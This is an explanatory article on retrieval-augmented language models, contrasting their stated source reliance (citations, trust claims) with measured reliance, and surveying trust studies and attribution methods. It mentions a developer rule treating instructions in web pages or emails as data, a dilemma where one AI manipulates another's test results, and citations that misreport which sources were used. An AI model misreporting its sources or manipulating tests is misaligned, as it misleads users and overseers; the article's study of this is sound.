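# Stated and revealed source reliance in retrieval-augmented language models

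## How a language model comes to answer from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and software adds them to a language model's input, so the model answers using both the question and the documents. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do many company tools that answer questions from internal files. The answer usually comes with citations, which most readers take as a report of where the answer came from. On request, a model will also produce an account of which sources it trusts and which it used. Researchers can test these accounts by changing or removing a document and checking whether the answer changes.

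### From question to cited answer

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a trained text generator to a searchable collection of documents. The combined system has two stores of information. One is parametric memory, which is what the model can answer from its trained weights without any document. The other is the document collection, which people can inspect and can replace when the world changes.

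In the simplest version, the user's question is the search query. A retrieval system scores every document by how well it matches the query, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Software then pastes the text of the highest-scoring documents into the model's input beside the question, and the model generates an answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a nearly minimal case, in which an off-the-shelf system searches Wikipedia and the retrieved text is joined to the question. This design does not force the model to use the retrieved text. It can also draw on any information about the question that its weights retain from training.

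Commercial systems add a decision about whether to search and, after a search, links from the reply to web pages. According to Google, its Gemini models first determine whether a search would improve the answer. If so, the model writes one or more queries and composes a reply from the results. The reply comes with data linking each stretch of text to web pages. In Google's example, about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, the sentence giving the score links to a page from Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record number of titles, links to that page and one from UEFA. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for search in its Claude models, describes similar links, each carrying up to 150 characters of the cited page. Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers questions about established facts directly, so some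 replies involve no retrieved text.

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the fixed, one-shot retrieval of early RAG with search agents that control when, what and how to retrieve. *ITER* (2026) describes a loop in which the model works through a series of sub-queries, examines the results of each search before searching again, and eventually combines what it has gathered into an answer or a report. Vendors now offer both arrangements. Microsoft has a fast mode that forwards the user's query unchanged and works from the top-ranked sources, and another in which the model manages the search. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI's *Web search* recommends a reasoning model, which can refine its searches as it reads. Anthropic estimates that a single fact takes one to three searches and that comparative research can take ten or more.

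To study what an answer is based on, an experimenter can choose the documents given to a fixed pipeline, but an agent's parametric memory influences which documents it retrieves. A query that contains a guess tends to return pages that repeat the guess.

It also becomes harder to say which pages count as sources. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that discards irrelevant results before they enter the context window, the text a model can process at one time. xAI's *Citations* distinguishes the list of every address the agent encountered from the links inside the answer, and warns that the answer need not refer to everything on the list. A page found in a search can therefore fail to reach the model, or reach it without affecting the answer. The answer can also cite pages that didn't affect it and omit some that did.

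### Parametric memory and knowledge conflict

Retrieval helps most where parametric memory is missing or out of date. It can also create a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between a retrieved document and parametric memory or between two retrieved documents.

Researchers call the first kind context-memory conflict. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a common cause is information that has changed since training. Suppose a tax rate changed after a model's training ended. The model's weights favour the old rate, but a retrieved page gives the new one, so the model should follow the page. If the page instead contained a misprint, the conflict would have the same form but the model should rely on its memory, so the disagreement alone is not enough to determine which source is right.

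The second kind is inter-context conflict, where pieces of the supplied text contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives noisy or misinformed retrieved documents as the typical example. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Not all of these involve error. Two pages can both be right if they give figures for different years, or if one names a city and the other names its country. The seven models in that study fell short on a dataset of 5,781 conflicts.

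Researchers also describe a third kind, intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question. It is mainly a complication here, because there may be no single fixed answer that the model would have given without the document.

Retrieved documents and parametric memory both influence a model's answers. *MillStone* (2025) summarises experiments on ConflictBank, a dataset of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which models were highly receptive to supplied evidence but also favoured evidence that agreed with what they had learned in training. Experimenters can use conflicts between a document and parametric memory to identify which of them produced an answer. When the two agree, the model may well give the same answer with or without the document, so an observer cannot identify the source from the answer.

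### Stated and revealed reliance

Economists face a similar problem with people, whose utility they cannot observe directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy. Preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences, and those people report when asked are called stated preferences. The two often differ, partly because reports lean towards ideals and socially approved answers. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They asked a model a general question, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and then made it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. They measured the deviation as |P(A | context) − P(A)|, where P(A) is how often the model picks principle A across ten paraphrases of the general question and P(A | context) is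 how often its concrete choices follow A. A deviation of 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is complete reversal. Over 23 general questions, it averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this deviation is probably an artefact of how the questions were paired. For example, one general question is about what people in general look for in a partner, while the concrete version assigns the model a character and makes it choose a date. A model could answer those differently without being inconsistent.

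The same distinction applies to sources. Stated reliance consists of a model's statements about which sources deserve trust or which it used, including its citations and explanations. Revealed reliance is how much a source changes the model's answer, measured by altering or removing the source. The analogy with shopping is imperfect because a purchase can be observed directly, while a single answer does not show what influenced it. An experimenter needs at least one more answer, generated with the source altered or absent, and a measure of how much the two answers differ. A mismatch between stated and revealed reliance does not imply dishonesty, because the process that generates the model's account of its sources may have no access to what drove the answer.

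An example helps to fix the ideas. Someone asks what internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat. The model can produce the standard figure, 74 °C, from its weights. The search returns a government food-safety page and a forum post by a home cook, both with the correct figure, and the model answers "74 °C" and cites the government page. The answer is right, and a reader who opens the page will find the number there. The reader still cannot tell:

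- whether the model would have given the same figure with no documents at all;
- whether the forum post contributed anything, since it could have shaped the answer without getting a citation;
- whether it mattered that the page came from a government, or whether the same words under a stranger's username would have done just as well;
- what the model would have written if the government page had carried a misprint, say 47 °C;
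- which of the two the model would have followed had they disagreed.

A reader who opens a cited page can check whether it supports the sentence, but not whether the model used it to produce the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that citing pages the model did not use may lead to misplaced trust.

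### Why the gap matters to users

None of this does any harm for the chicken question. But an answer about last month's change in a benefit rule looks the same on the screen, and there it matters a good deal whether the cited page influenced the answer. Users can see the citation but have no practical way to check this, which raises the question of how much a citation by itself affects their trust.

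Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested this with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers, cut to at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to see zero, one, or five citations, and varied whether the citations were valid or random. Valid citations were the top results of a Google search for the finished answer, and random ones were web addresses from other participants' questions. Even the valid citations played no part in producing the answers, so revealed reliance on the cited pages was zero in every condition.

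Trust still rose with citations, from an average rating of 7.73 with none to 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. The increase held even for random citations, a finding that drew attention, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the regression that Ding and colleagues report, having a citation raises the rating by 0.39 points and having a random one lowers it by 0.27, which leaves about 0.13 for random citations over none. Given the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.1, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as independent. The gap between valid and random citations is a little odd, because both appeared as bare numerals that looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and people did that for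 only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

The experiment also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, where checking meant hovering over a numeral to see the address, whether or not they opened the page. This is a correlation, and Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt prompts people to check. Although the experiment has a reputation for showing that checking lowers trust, trust in later answers did not drop after a check, even when the address shown was random.

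*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on bad citations, from a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. It used answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions of public interest. Reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. When each question was considered separately, the increase was significant for only three of the nine. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the effect is modest. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. The indicators had small effects on first impressions, and ratings often did not differ from those for a plain answer. Icons in a screenshot are a weaker treatment than live links, so the two results are compatible. Citations probably raise trust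 somewhat, with little sign that the increase depends on whether they are valid.

Users could protect themselves by reading the sources. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US users, about 95% of whom reported verifying chatbot answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. However, observed use of references was low in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), which recorded 12 students using nine chat systems to answer questions and judge the answers' accuracy. Rates of hovering and clicking on references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at roughly 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is very small, but the low rate is consistent with the hovering figures from Ding and colleagues.

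Experience does not reliably correct misplaced trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss short science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. People who read a cited answer about a drug dose or a tax rule rarely get such feedback.

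## What a model can say about its sources

Someone who doubts the model's answer about chicken can ask about its sources. The model might reply with a general principle, an opinion about a website, or an account of how it arrived at 74 °C. These claims are about different things, so it would take different evidence to disprove each one.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
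| General norm | "I prefer primary sources." | The model usually follows secondary sources when the two conflict. |
| Rating of a named outlet | "The food agency's website is 9 out of 10 for reliability." | The website has a worse record than the rating implies. |
| Choice between two sources | "I trust the agency over the forum." | The model follows the forum when they disagree. |
| Report of use | "I took the figure from the agency's page." | Changing the figure on the page would have left the answer as it was. |
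| Reasoning trace | "The agency is official, so I'll use its figure." | The page's official status made no difference to the answer. |
| Citation | A link to the agency's page after "74 °C" | The page doesn't support the sentence, or the model didn't use it. |

A rating describes only the outlet, so a model could rate a website accurately and then ignore it. General norms and choices are harder to interpret. "Prefer primary sources" is advice, which can be bad without being false. It becomes a claim about behaviour only when the model presents it as its own practice. "I trust the agency over the forum" can be a recommendation to the reader or a prediction of what the model will do, and the recommendation could be sound even if the prediction is wrong.

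A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Unlike a report written afterwards, it can influence the answer. Researchers have to test separately whether either one accurately describes what the model used.

### Norms that developers write

The documents developers publish on how their models should behave include norms about sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude should act on (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from other material that enters a conversation. It classes search results, documents and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgment. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, while showing "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality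 or unreliable websites".

Claude should treat instructions inside an input such as an email or a web page as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account without directly following them. This rule doesn't determine how far Claude should believe the rest of the email. A government page, for example, can be an excellent source on cooking temperatures but has no authority to give Claude instructions.

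The norm on belief is much looser and doesn't specify which websites are unreliable or how much skepticism is appropriate. In the web edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say Anthropic might separately provide guidance on weighting search results of differing reliability, and may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. The looseness seems deliberate, since they generally favour good judgment over strict rules, though they acknowledge that rules make violations easier to identify. An observer can tell whether Claude carried out an instruction in an email, but would struggle to show that it wasn't skeptical enough of a forum post.

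OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, on October 29, 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A false report of which documents a model used would presumably breach this value. The previous revision, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

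The Spec also contains a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Like Anthropic's rule about emails, the hierarchy covers whose instructions count. It doesn't help a model choose between two web pages that give different cooking temperatures, because the temperatures are factual claims rather than instructions.

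A section added to the Spec in October bears more directly on stated reliance. It covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes. Mowshowitz summarises part of the advice as integrating what the model knows about the user silently or naturally when possible. This is reasonable, since few people want their medical history repeated whenever they ask for a recipe, but a model that follows the advice will rely on information that its answer never mentions. The advice as Mowshowitz summarises it is about a user's history and should not be read as permission to leave out web sources.

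### From written norms to applied ones

The norm a developer writes for a model, the norm the model recites when asked, and the norm its answers follow are three different things. Training could easily teach a model to recite a norm without applying it. Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in its training, so Claude may well be able to summarise it accurately, but that would show only that Claude had learned the text.

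Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Neither statement is specifically about sources.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SpecEval* that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. They proposed a minimum standard that a model should consistently satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. This rightly compares the written norm with the applied one, but it is still a test of consistency. If a company's models all rated a slick but unreliable website as a good source, the judge would probably approve an answer that relied on it.

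### Ratings of news outlets

Ratings of outlets are easier to check because human experts rate outlets too. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) collected ratings of news outlets from nine models made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. The average Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and human experts. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller models made more errors.

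A correlation of 0.50 means the ratings are informative about quality, but many outlets are rated too high or too low. The higher agreement among the models is only weak evidence that they are right, because they probably learned from much of the same text and could share its mistakes. For the same reason, asking a second model about a website is a weaker check than it seems.

In their default configurations, all nine models also showed a liberal bias when rating US outlets. When Yang and Menczer assigned a model a partisan role, its ratings moved strongly in favour of outlets on that side. An outlet's record of accuracy doesn't change with the role in the prompt, so at least some of these ratings must be wrong.

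### Testimony from scientists and spiritual leaders

Giving each source a single score also assumes that it is equally credible on every claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) tested whether models make that assumption. The first experiment reused statements from an earlier study of people in 24 countries. The statements are meaningless New-Age prose, such as a line about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", and were attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 7. Among the 301 people Guan matched with the models, the scientist averaged 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69, a gap of 0.64 before rounding.

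Guan gave the same task to six models in two formats. In one, the model answered as itself, and in the other, it was told to answer as a real participant described in the prompt. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, the preference reversed, and the model rated the spiritual leader above the scientist. The other two were ties.

Guan then rewrote the statements with physics terms like "entropy" and "decoherence", keeping them just as meaningless. The scientist now had the higher rating in ten of the twelve combinations. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's ratings, which fell by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the scientist's never rose by more than 0.89.

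Guan interprets the models' ratings as tracking how well a speaker's role fits the wording, not a general deference to science. That seems right, and it makes the ratings hard to interpret as trust. The statements make no claims that could be right or wrong, so a model may in effect be rating how likely such a person is to talk that way. The evidence is also thinner than twelve combinations suggest. There were only two statements of each kind, and when the models answered as themselves, the 301 trials were repeats of four prompts. The largest reversals, of 4.60 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.92 for Llama-3.3-70B, arose because both models gave the scientist the minimum score on every trial. No people rated the physics versions, so human ratings might have shifted in the same direction.

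Another of Guan's experiments comes closer to measuring revealed reliance, because it tests how much a speaker's endorsement changes the model's confidence in a claim. The prompt describes a fictional village where two people forecast the river level each week. A log shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The model then rates the truth of various claims that one or the other endorses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

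All six models used the log. They chose to consult the better forecaster in 96–100% of trials, and that forecaster's endorsement of a new river forecast raised their confidence by 15.5 to 41.1 points more than the other forecaster's did. For claims about the natural causes of local events, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, the difference was 18.2 to 30.3 points in five of the models. For claims that spirits caused the same events, the difference was at most 5.8 points.

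Much of that last result could be a floor effect, since the models initially gave spirit claims almost no credence. Guan checked this by having the models play villagers in a world where people believe in spirits, which raised the starting credence well above zero. The difference between natural and spiritual claims persisted in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen. However, the models may have been imitating how a believer would answer, which makes this check less conclusive.

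The sixth model, Llama, picked the better forecaster almost every time, but that forecaster's word moved it only 3.3 points more than the other's on claims about natural causes. A model's choice between two sources can therefore be a poor guide to how much either one will move it on a particular claim. Guan's main comparison for the field is Learn2Discern, a 2026 benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment of it. Llama's result arguably shows neither problem, since someone with a good record at forecasting rivers may not be qualified to diagnose fevers.

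### How the question makes or removes a gap

Models' stated preferences also depend on how the experimenter asks for them. The clearest evidence comes from two studies that compared the values models state, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the choices they make, though neither study tested sources.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To get stated preferences, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between every pair of values, using five wordings such as "Which is more important to uphold". To get revealed preferences, they used AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 scenarios that each offer two actions backed by different values. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are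 helping terminal patients. They gave a value a point each time the model chose an action backed by that value over one backed by another, then ranked the values by total points.

The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 items, a correlation needs to be beyond roughly ±0.5 to stand out from chance, so the results are consistent with no relationship and don't show a reversal. The scenarios may also explain part of the discrepancy, since a model could reasonably rank privacy below truthfulness in the abstract but find the particular breaches of privacy in the dilemmas bad enough to avoid.

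Stated rankings also varied more across the five wordings than revealed rankings did across five settings, such as healthcare and education. Adding definitions of the values made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem was not the meaning of the words.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) suspected that some of the mismatch came from forcing models to choose. They reused the 16 values and the dilemmas with 24 models, but in some conditions also let the model answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They then based the ranking only on the comparisons where the model picked a side.

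| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For example, suppose a model has a firm preference in 30 of the 120 pairs of values. If it must always choose, its answers to the other 90 depend on incidental details of wording or order, yet they count as much in the ranking as the firm ones. Allowing neutral answers removes these arbitrary choices. In the dilemmas, though, many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a stable ranking, and the correlation collapsed.

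The same model can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on the answers it is allowed to give. The higher correlation covers only the comparisons on which a model volunteered a preference, and models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the stated questions. Reporting a correlation of 0.7 without the rate of neutral answers would therefore be misleading.

The same problem probably affects questions about sources. Whether a news agency or a hospital's website is more trustworthy depends on the topic. If a model has to choose anyway, some of the resulting ranking will be arbitrary and will fail to predict which source the model follows. Studies that compare models' prompted judgments of sources with the sources they follow in actual conflicts have this weakness. Allowing "it depends" as an answer would help only if the studies also reported how often models chose it.

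Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' choices match their stated rankings. They put each model's stated ranking into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and ran the dilemmas again. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that such prompts improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values but only about 4% with six. A company that adds "prefer primary sources" to its system prompt is giving the model one norm instead of a ranking of sixteen, so the prompt may work better, but the company would still need to test whether the answers change.

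## Measuring how much a document moved the answer

Revealed reliance is the causal effect of a specified change to a model's documents on its answer. It is the difference between the answer the model gave and the answer it would have given with that change and the rest of the input held fixed.

Revealed reliance = score of the answer with the documents as supplied − score of the answer after the change

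The score can be the probability of a particular option, a numerical estimate, or 1 if the answer matches a document's claim and 0 if it doesn't. A reliance figure means little unless the experimenter states what changed and how they scored the answer.

### Removing, relabelling and altering a document

In the chicken example, a government page and a forum post both give 74 °C. An experimenter could change the government page in three ways:

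- Remove it. If the model still answers 74 °C, it did not need the page.
- Keep the text but attribute it to a forum user. If the answer stays the same, the page's official status made no difference.
- Keep the government's name but change the figure to 47 °C. If the model now answers 47 °C, its answer follows whatever figure the page gives.

A model could easily answer 74 with the original documents, 74 with the official page removed, and 47 with the page's figure altered. Its memory and the forum post would supply the answer when the page was missing, but it would still copy an error from the page when it was present. Removing the page would therefore show no reliance on it and altering the figure would show complete reliance, with each result correct for the change tested. Altering the figure also creates a disagreement that the original documents didn't contain, so the result partly reflects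 how the model handles conflict.

### Source preference

Relabelling reveals little when all the documents agree, because the model has nothing to choose between. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) therefore uses conflicting documents. Each prompt contains two tables about an invented person, building or other entity. The tables differ in one entry, such as a date of birth, and the model chooses between the two values by answering A or B. The experiment records the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters, rather than its reply, and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, raw probabilities of 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B become 0.55 and 0.45.

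They do this once without source labels and once with table A attributed to, say, a civil registry and table B to a social media user. The source preference is the difference:

Source preference = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

If the labels raise the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.80, the source preference is 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25. This figure measures the combined effect of both labels, so it can't be used to tell whether the registry's name made A more credible or the username made B less so. Schuster and colleagues also compared each type of source with a table marked "No source available", which comes closer to isolating the effect of one label.

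The measured preference depends on the model's starting probability. Suppose the labels triple the odds on A. A model that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.75, a preference of +0.25. A model that strongly favours whichever table comes first moves from 0.95 to 0.98 when A is first and from 0.05 to 0.14 when A is second, an average of +0.06. Across the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, stronger position bias was correlated with weaker source preferences (rank correlation −0.4), so they consider their estimates conservative. This effect is also a reason for caution when comparing preference sizes between models.

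### The Source Preference Index

When the answer is a number, an experimenter can measure how far it moved. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models simulated workplace chats in which four sources disagree, and asked for a single estimate. They adapted their Source Preference Index (SPI) from research on how people take advice. In a typical experiment of that kind, a person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's figure and then revises. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the adviser's figure, as a share of the whole distance. A model reading a chat has no first estimate to revise, so Pradhan and Goley start from the average of the other sources:

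SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the figure from the source under study. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what percentage of a company's customers stay with the company. A senior partner guesses 85, a bank reports 82 and one of the customers reports 80, so the consensus is about 82. An analyst reports 49, which is the focal value. If the model estimates 54, the index is (54 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28 / −33, or about 0.85.

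An SPI of 0 means the model stayed with the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. A plain average of the four sources would be 74, which gives an SPI of 0.25. The SPI of 0.85 therefore means the model gave the analyst's figure much more weight than the other three sources combined.

The index assumes that the model would have given the consensus figure if the analyst had said nothing. If it would instead have hedged and answered 75, the analyst moved it 21 of the 26 points from 75 to 49, for an index of 0.81. The assumption matters less when the experimenter compares two versions of one chat that differ only in how the analyst describes the work, because the assumed starting point cancels out of the difference.

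Comparisons between chats with different levels of agreement are much less reliable. Suppose the bank and the customer agree with the analyst, giving figures of 48 and 45. The average of the other three sources falls to about 59, and its gap from the analyst's figure shrinks from 33 points to 10. A one-point change in the model's estimate then moves the index by about 0.10 instead of 0.03. Pradhan and Goley therefore draw their main conclusions only from comparisons between chats with the same level of agreement. They also ran a version in which they asked the model which source it would rely on most, without asking for an estimate, because a precise number might influence the estimate even if the model didn't rate its source as credible.

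### Leave-one-out influence

Many answers are neither a choice between two options nor a number. For these, a common measure is leave-one-out influence, which *AttriBoT* (2024) defines as the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when one document is missing:

Influence of document i = log P(response, given all documents) − log P(response, given all documents except i)

If a response has probability 0.9 with the document and 0.2 without it, the influence is ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or about 1.5. Software feeds the original response to the model and records the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses the average drop in log probability per token, which makes long and short answers easier to compare.

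One drawback of scoring the original text is that removing the government page makes any phrase the model borrowed from it less likely, even if the model would have given the same temperature in other words. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, avoid this by generating new answers without the document and checking whether they match the answer the document supports. For yes-or-no questions, Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tracks the probability of "Yes" and looks for the document whose removal shifts it most in either direction. Naphade also removes all the documents at once and calls the average size of the resulting shift the model's plasticity.

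With twenty documents, the basic method needs 21 runs, one with all the documents and one with each document left out. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of each omission, and the number of runs it needs depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of documents. The supporting experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

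### When two documents contain the same fact

Leave-one-out influence fails when documents duplicate each other. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.2 from memory and 0.9 when it is given one or both copies of a news report. Removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so each copy scores zero, although together they raised the probability by 0.7. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem in training data, where two copyright owners with nearly identical material could both receive no royalties.

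Duplicates are common in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark whose passages come from a relevance search, and found that in 28% of questions a passage outside the official evidence supplied a required fact by itself. They then tested how duplicates affect removal experiments, using long PDF documents in which a value from a chart often reappears in the text or a summary. They covered up the official evidence for each question and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

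When the input contained another copy of the fact, 76–94% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct after Yuan and colleagues covered the official passage. Only 20–53% stayed correct after they covered every copy they had found. For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering the official passage made no difference but covering every copy did, so the single-passage test missed a real dependence on the document. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers (about 4–10%), so the amount of text covered is unlikely to explain the effect. The percentages rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large in all four models.

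Removing one passage shows whether the answer depends on that passage, and removing every copy shows whether it depends on the fact they state. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test shows which copy the model used. If two pages are identical, no removal experiment can determine this.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit among documents that overlap. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among a group of players. If the documents are added to the model's input one at a time, each gets credit for the change it makes in the answer's probability. A document's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders.

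Suppose a model retrieves two copies of a news report. Whichever copy comes first raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, an increase of 0.7, and the other then adds nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35.

For n documents, the value of document i is:

φ(i) = sum, over every set S of documents that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

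Here v(S) is the probability of the answer when the model sees only the documents in S, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the documents in S arrive before i.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide revenue among the documents used to generate a summary. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the values add up to the total effect, documents that contribute equally get equal credit, a document that never changes the score gets zero, and if two scores are added together, each document's value for the combined score is the sum of its values for the two.

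Unlike leave-one-out influence, Shapley values also don't distinguish the two copies from a pair of documents that the model needs together, such as two companies' annual reports when the question is which company earned more.

| | Neither document | Either one alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a report | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Two reports needed together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

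The Shapley values are the same, although the model can do without one of the copies and can't do without either annual report. Leave-one-out influence separates the two cases, so it's worth reporting both measures. (For simplicity, the table measures influence as a drop in probability instead of log-probability.)

Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If ten other websites republish a government page, each of the eleven versions gets 0.7 / 11, or about 0.06, and the original looks unimportant. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect with ContextCite, a method that estimates each passage's influence from answers to random selections of the input. When a copy was present, the official passage scored about a third as high as official passages without copies. All the copies together scored about as high as a single passage would have.

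The main practical obstacle to an exact calculation is the number of model runs. It needs an answer for every possible set of documents, so ten documents take 1,024 runs, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this by having a language model split the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, then calculating each source's share of the credit from those scores. It never reruns the answering model without a source, so its results divide credit for supporting the answer but don't measure revealed reliance.

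### Controls

A difference between two answers is evidence of reliance only if the experimenter has ruled out other causes, such as document order. Models often favour whichever document comes first or last, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair of tables in both orders. Deleting a document can also renumber the ones after it. If document 3 becomes document 2, the original answer's citation to document 3 becomes improbable for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *The Laws of Context Allocation* avoids this by giving each document a permanent identifier.

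What a model learned in training can also affect which source it appears to rely on. A model that has learned someone's date of birth may choose the table with the correct date whatever its label. To avoid this, Schuster and colleagues used invented entities and created the conflicting values by, for example, moving a date by up to a year or a budget by up to 20%. Without source labels, the models chose the altered values about as often as the originals (49–54% of the time), so the alterations themselves did not noticeably affect the choice. The sources were also invented, with names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", to prevent the reputation of a real newspaper or agency from affecting the result. This makes the experiment less realistic, because it covers only conflicts about things absent from the model's training data, and people often ask about things that are in it.

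A label can affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the source. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred newspapers with high circulation to those with low circulation. When they replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID" and kept similar numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models had not simply favoured the larger number. Leaving a label out isn't entirely neutral. When they deleted the words "No source available", the preference for labelled tables became weaker, perhaps because a missing label doesn't imply a missing source.

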